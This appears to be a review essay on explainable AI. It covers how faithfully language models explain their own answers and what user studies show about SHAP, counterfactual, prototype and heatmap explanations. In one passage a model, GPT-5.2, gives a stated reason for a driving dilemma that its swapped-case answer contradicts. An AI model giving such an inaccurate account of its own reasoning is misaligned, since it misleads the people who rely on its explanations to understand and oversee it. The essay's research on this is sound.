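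Edits that look more reasonable to people can be a worse guide to the model. When a prompt made the models first list the words behind their answer, their edits overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. But for the largest Qwen model on film reviews, this prompt lowered the success rate from 94% to 83%.

Both families are from 2024, so this evidence compares models by size rather than release date. In the 2025 tests with exact boundaries, more capable models had no consistent advantage. Those tests included no models newer than o3, so it is still unknown whether newer models can state valid and minimal counterfactuals.

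Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did test newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on an easier task. The models only had to explain their answers in words. Other language models then predicted how each one would answer a similar question, with and without its explanation. The similar questions came from real records that differed in at most two features, so they stayed on the data distribution. The score is

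(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 78% removes 8 of the 30 points of error and scores 27%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Scores rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

For 5% to 15% of the explanations, every predictor was wrong. In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, for instance, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

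The study also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, about nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap, so most of it must come from reasoning that any capable model could supply. An observer can learn from such reasoning that blood pressure matters to a diagnosis, but a minimal counterfactual also has to give the reading at which this particular model would change its answer.

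## What people can do with each kind of explanation

A user study can test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output, which is a sign of understanding. It can also test whether the explanation helps them perform better, by catching the model's errors or making better decisions. Studies can also measure preferences, meaning whether people like the explanation and trust the model.

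Success on one outcome, such as predicting a model's decisions, is weak evidence of success on another, such as spotting its mistakes. A loan officer who knows that model F adds income and savings can predict all its decisions, but she may not know which approved borrowers will fail to repay. A colleague who always follows F makes decisions as good as F's without understanding it. Either of them might like a clear explanation of a mistaken decision and trust F more because of it.

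Researchers have tested few methods on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 21% included user testing and only about 7% tested the specific properties of their method. Computational scores are not a good substitute for user testing, because an explanation that reflects the model more accurately helps people only if that accuracy also improves their understanding (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026). Most of the studies below gave volunteers simplified tasks, so their results may not carry over to doctors or loan officers.

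### SHAP scores and counterfactuals on the same task

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, measured understanding, performance and trust in the same 236 people. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had them estimate Dutch house prices from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. A random forest provided a predicted price. Each person was in one of four groups, which saw:

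- the predicted price alone
- the price and SHAP scores
- the price and a counterfactual, giving the changes that would lower the prediction by €50,000
- the price and an interval counterfactual, giving a range for each feature instead of a single value.

For the refused loan applicant, an interval counterfactual under F could be an income of 0.6 to 0.8 and savings of 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest values in these ranges add up to 1, so F approves every combination within them.

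In the first 20 trials, participants saw the predicted price and any explanation before estimating the true price. In the next 20, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. In the last 30, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the model. The table shows the change in error, in standardised units, for each type of explanation compared with no explanation.

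| Outcome | SHAP | Counterfactual | Interval counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the true price, with the model's help | −0.10, not significant | −0.12, not significant | −0.16, significant |
| Error in the true price, without help | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
| Error in predicting the model's output | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
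| Choosing the model, all features shown | no significant change | no significant change | more often |
| Choosing the model, three features hidden | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of explanation, so their results don't support their conclusion that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior to the others. The estimates of −0.10, −0.12 and −0.16 are close together, and only the last passed the threshold for significance.

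They also treat the lower error in the first trials as better understanding of the model. I think it is only better performance, since none of the explanations helped people predict the model's output. People who saw intervals may have just stayed closer to the predicted price. Trusting the model more was reasonable in this experiment because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But the model's accuracy never varied, so we can't tell whether intervals would also have made people follow a worse model.

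The groups had the same task and model, but their explanations had different foils. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from an average, while both kinds of counterfactual explain why it is not €50,000 lower. Using houses worth €50,000 less as SHAP's background data would have made the comparison fairer.

An older comparison by Goyal and colleagues used pictures. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022), users were right 77.8% of the time when they saw which regions would have to change for the label to change, 74.3% with a non-counterfactual explanation that highlighted regions, and 71.1% with no explanation. The study had only 26 participants, and the differences were not statistically significant at the usual level.

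### Counterfactual and causal explanations

Warren, Keane and Byrne compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, using a simulated app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses five features: units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person's stomach is full. The 127 participants predicted the app's output in 40 cases, with feedback after each one, and then in 40 new cases without feedback.

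Three groups received different feedback. If John was over the limit, the counterfactual group might read that he would have been under it if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group would read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group would read only that he was over the limit. The causal explanation is similar to an attribution that reports only the top feature, since neither shows how much that feature would have to change.

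| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but by fewer than two correct answers in 40. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either of the other groups'. The counterfactual group scored significantly higher on satisfaction and trust than the causal group, but not significantly higher than the control group. The causal group predicted the app's behavior at least as well as the control group did, but someone who looked only at satisfaction might conclude that causal explanations were worse than none.

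Between the two sets of cases, accuracy improved for gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not for units, weight or drinking time. This suggests that people will find it hard to learn a model's cut-offs from a series of single numbers. The pattern was the same whichever explanation people received, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals work better for two-valued features.

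In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) used a similar app and added a less familiar subject, the safety of chemicals. In their first experiment, 177 people rated explanations of 16 decisions and then predicted 16 new ones. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but did not predict the decisions better with them. In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did.

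The app was always right in both experiments, so the correct answer should have been the same whether people were predicting its decision or making their own. Yet counterfactuals had an advantage only when people made their own decisions. This is a good reason not to assume that an explanation helpful for one task will help with a closely related one, though the experiments would need repeating to rule out chance.

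Familiarity with the topic also affected accuracy. People were more accurate about alcohol than about chemicals when the app was right, but less accurate about alcohol in two further experiments where its decisions and explanations were wrong. Prior knowledge probably helped them when it agreed with the app and misled them when it didn't. Most loan applicants know little about credit scoring, so the chemical cases may better indicate how they would respond.

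### What people learn from prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested MMD-critic in a small pilot study, which Jitkrittum presents in his slides. Four men saw six groups of animals from one species, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new picture to one of the groups. Each man answered 18 questions after three practice questions, and worked under all four conditions in a balanced order.

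| What participants saw | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes alone | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

When criticisms were added to prototypes, accuracy was 12.5 points higher and each question took about 20 seconds longer. With only four participants, and standard deviations of 41 points for prototypes alone and 20 points with criticisms, a gap of this size could easily be chance. The larger gap between chosen and random examples is more promising, but it comes from the same four people. They preferred prototypes with criticisms to random examples and to the full set, and one said that criticisms made it easier to find the defining features of a group.

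Even a large version of this experiment would show only that people had learned what the groups look like. The participants sorted pictures rather than predicting the output of a separate classifier, so the pilot didn't test whether prototypes and criticisms help people understand a model.

In *Tree Space Prototypes*, Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict a model's output better with prototypes or with Shapley values. The model was an ensemble of decision trees, and they chose prototypes using the similarity between inputs in that ensemble. People predicted the output better with prototypes (p ≈ 0.035). This is moderate evidence for prototypes that depend on the model, but it doesn't extend to prototypes chosen from the raw data alone or to criticisms.

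A much larger study by Cai and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues also describe, compared examples from the same class with examples from other classes. Its 1,150 participants drew common objects for a classifier to recognise. After drawing an avocado, for example, some saw other people's drawings of avocados, and others saw similar drawings of pears or potatoes. The explanations made a difference only when the classifier had failed to recognise a drawing. In those cases, drawings of the same object improved people's ratings of how well they understood the system, but drawings of other objects did not.

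Contrastive examples did poorly here, but this was not a strong test of them. People could see examples from three classes at once, so they had no single foil to focus on. In addition, the ratings measure how well people felt they understood the system, which may differ from how well they could predict it.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies of explanations for image classifiers, each with 50 people from Mechanical Turk. They tested two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet, and two networks that classify by comparing images with prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with the explanation for one prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers left out the species names so that participants had to use the explanation.

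| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. But the study had no group without explanations, so we don't know how many of these people would have believed anyway. The figures do show that the explanations were not much help in telling right predictions from wrong ones. The gap between the columns was largest for ProtoPNet, at about 20 points, and smallest for ProtoTree, at about 3.

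In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the classifier was right, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When it was wrong, the rate with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, no better than guessing. People could still identify the label the classifier had chosen 53.6% of the time, so GradCAM gave them some understanding of the model but did not help them catch its errors.

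These figures are not a fair ranking of heatmaps against prototypes. Kim, Meister and colleagues had to simplify ProtoTree's explanations heavily, and participants made only the last two decisions in its tree. The researchers also don't report how participants did on this task when the prototype networks were wrong. GradCAM and BagNet don't perturb the input, so the results don't apply directly to LIME or SHAP, which do.

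Another problem with the prototype networks is that the matches they show make sense to users only if users see the same similarities, and none of the results suggest that they did. Participants' ratings of the matches had a correlation of just 0.06 with ProtoTree's own scores. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52. Neither was significant, and both are very imprecise because, judging by the p-values, each rests on only about ten values.

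People still preferred a model with explanations unless one without them was, on average, 6.2% more accurate in a low-risk setting, such as identifying birds for education, or 10.9% more accurate in a high-risk one, such as driving. Giving up that much accuracy would be a mistake if the explanations can't help them catch errors. After learning how well they had done, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

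Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared how well attribution maps and the nearest training images helped people judge whether a classifier's label was correct. The maps were no more effective than the images. On the harder task of identifying dog breeds, people with attribution maps did worse than the classifier alone. This is evidence that real examples are at least a serious alternative to attributions. However, the study tested nearest neighbours rather than prototypes, which might not do as well.

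Counterfactual explanations can also give people false confidence. Warren, Keane and Byrne describe a study in which van der Waa and colleagues used a simulated app that recommends insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules reported understanding the app better than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong. An applicant who feels she understands a refusal may likewise be less inclined to contest it, even if the lender made a mistake.

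### Whether plausible counterfactuals help people more

None of the experiments above varied only whether the explanation avoided off-distribution inputs, so they don't show whether avoiding them helps people. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested this directly with a game called the Alien Zoo. Players choose up to six leaves from each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, and the pack grows or shrinks depending on the mixture. After every two rounds, players see a counterfactual, a different choice that would have made the pack grow more. In an earlier experiment, described in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), players did better with counterfactuals than without them.

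Kuhl and colleagues gave one group of players the closest counterfactuals and the other only counterfactuals that appeared in the training data. They expected the second group to learn more, because it would see what the data were like. After they excluded careless players, 74 remained. By the last two of the 12 rounds, the group with the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs. The difference over the whole game was not significant, and the groups rated the explanations as equally helpful.

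The groups were also about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, with no significant difference between them. Players with plausible counterfactuals did significantly better than guessing, but those with the closest counterfactuals did not. The group with larger packs therefore didn't show better explicit knowledge of the rule.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility didn't help because novices didn't know what was normal for aliens. The plausible counterfactuals were also farther from the players' own choices, which may have made them harder to learn from.

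The design of the data is a more basic problem. The researchers started with a data set that contained every combination of plants equally often, then trained the model on a sample of it, so combinations outside the sample were as realistic as those inside it. The plants had no equivalent of the correlation between income and savings. Restricting counterfactuals to the training data made them more distant but could not make them more realistic, so the experiment tested the restriction's drawback but not its possible benefit.

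Delaney and colleagues showed 42 people handwritten digits, a familiar kind of data, that a network had misread, such as a 5 it took for a 3. They asked people to edit each picture so that the network would read it correctly. People made larger, meaningful changes rather than minimal edits, and these changes brought the picture closer to prototypes of the correct class, which the researchers had selected with MMD-critic. This suggests that people naturally produce plausible counterfactuals when they know what the data should look like. But someone trying to help a network read a 5 has an obvious reason to draw a clear one, and the experiment didn't test which counterfactuals help people understand the network.

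People's preferences also give plausibility some support. Delaney and colleagues summarise work by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals from a newer method as more realistic, typical and suitable than those from Wachter's. For recourse, however, people may care more about effort than realism. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 people and a two-day study in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications. It concludes that methods should tailor their measure of effort to each person, because a user and a model's designer can disagree about how hard a change would be.

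A better test of plausibility would use features that participants know to be correlated. Researchers could tell one group of refused applicants that G would approve them at (0.5, 0) and another that it would approve them at (0.5, 0.45), then ask both groups to predict G's decisions about new people. I expect the first group would do better, because (0.5, 0), though less plausible, shows that income alone is enough. The second group should do better if asked how much someone with an income of 0.5 usually has in savings.
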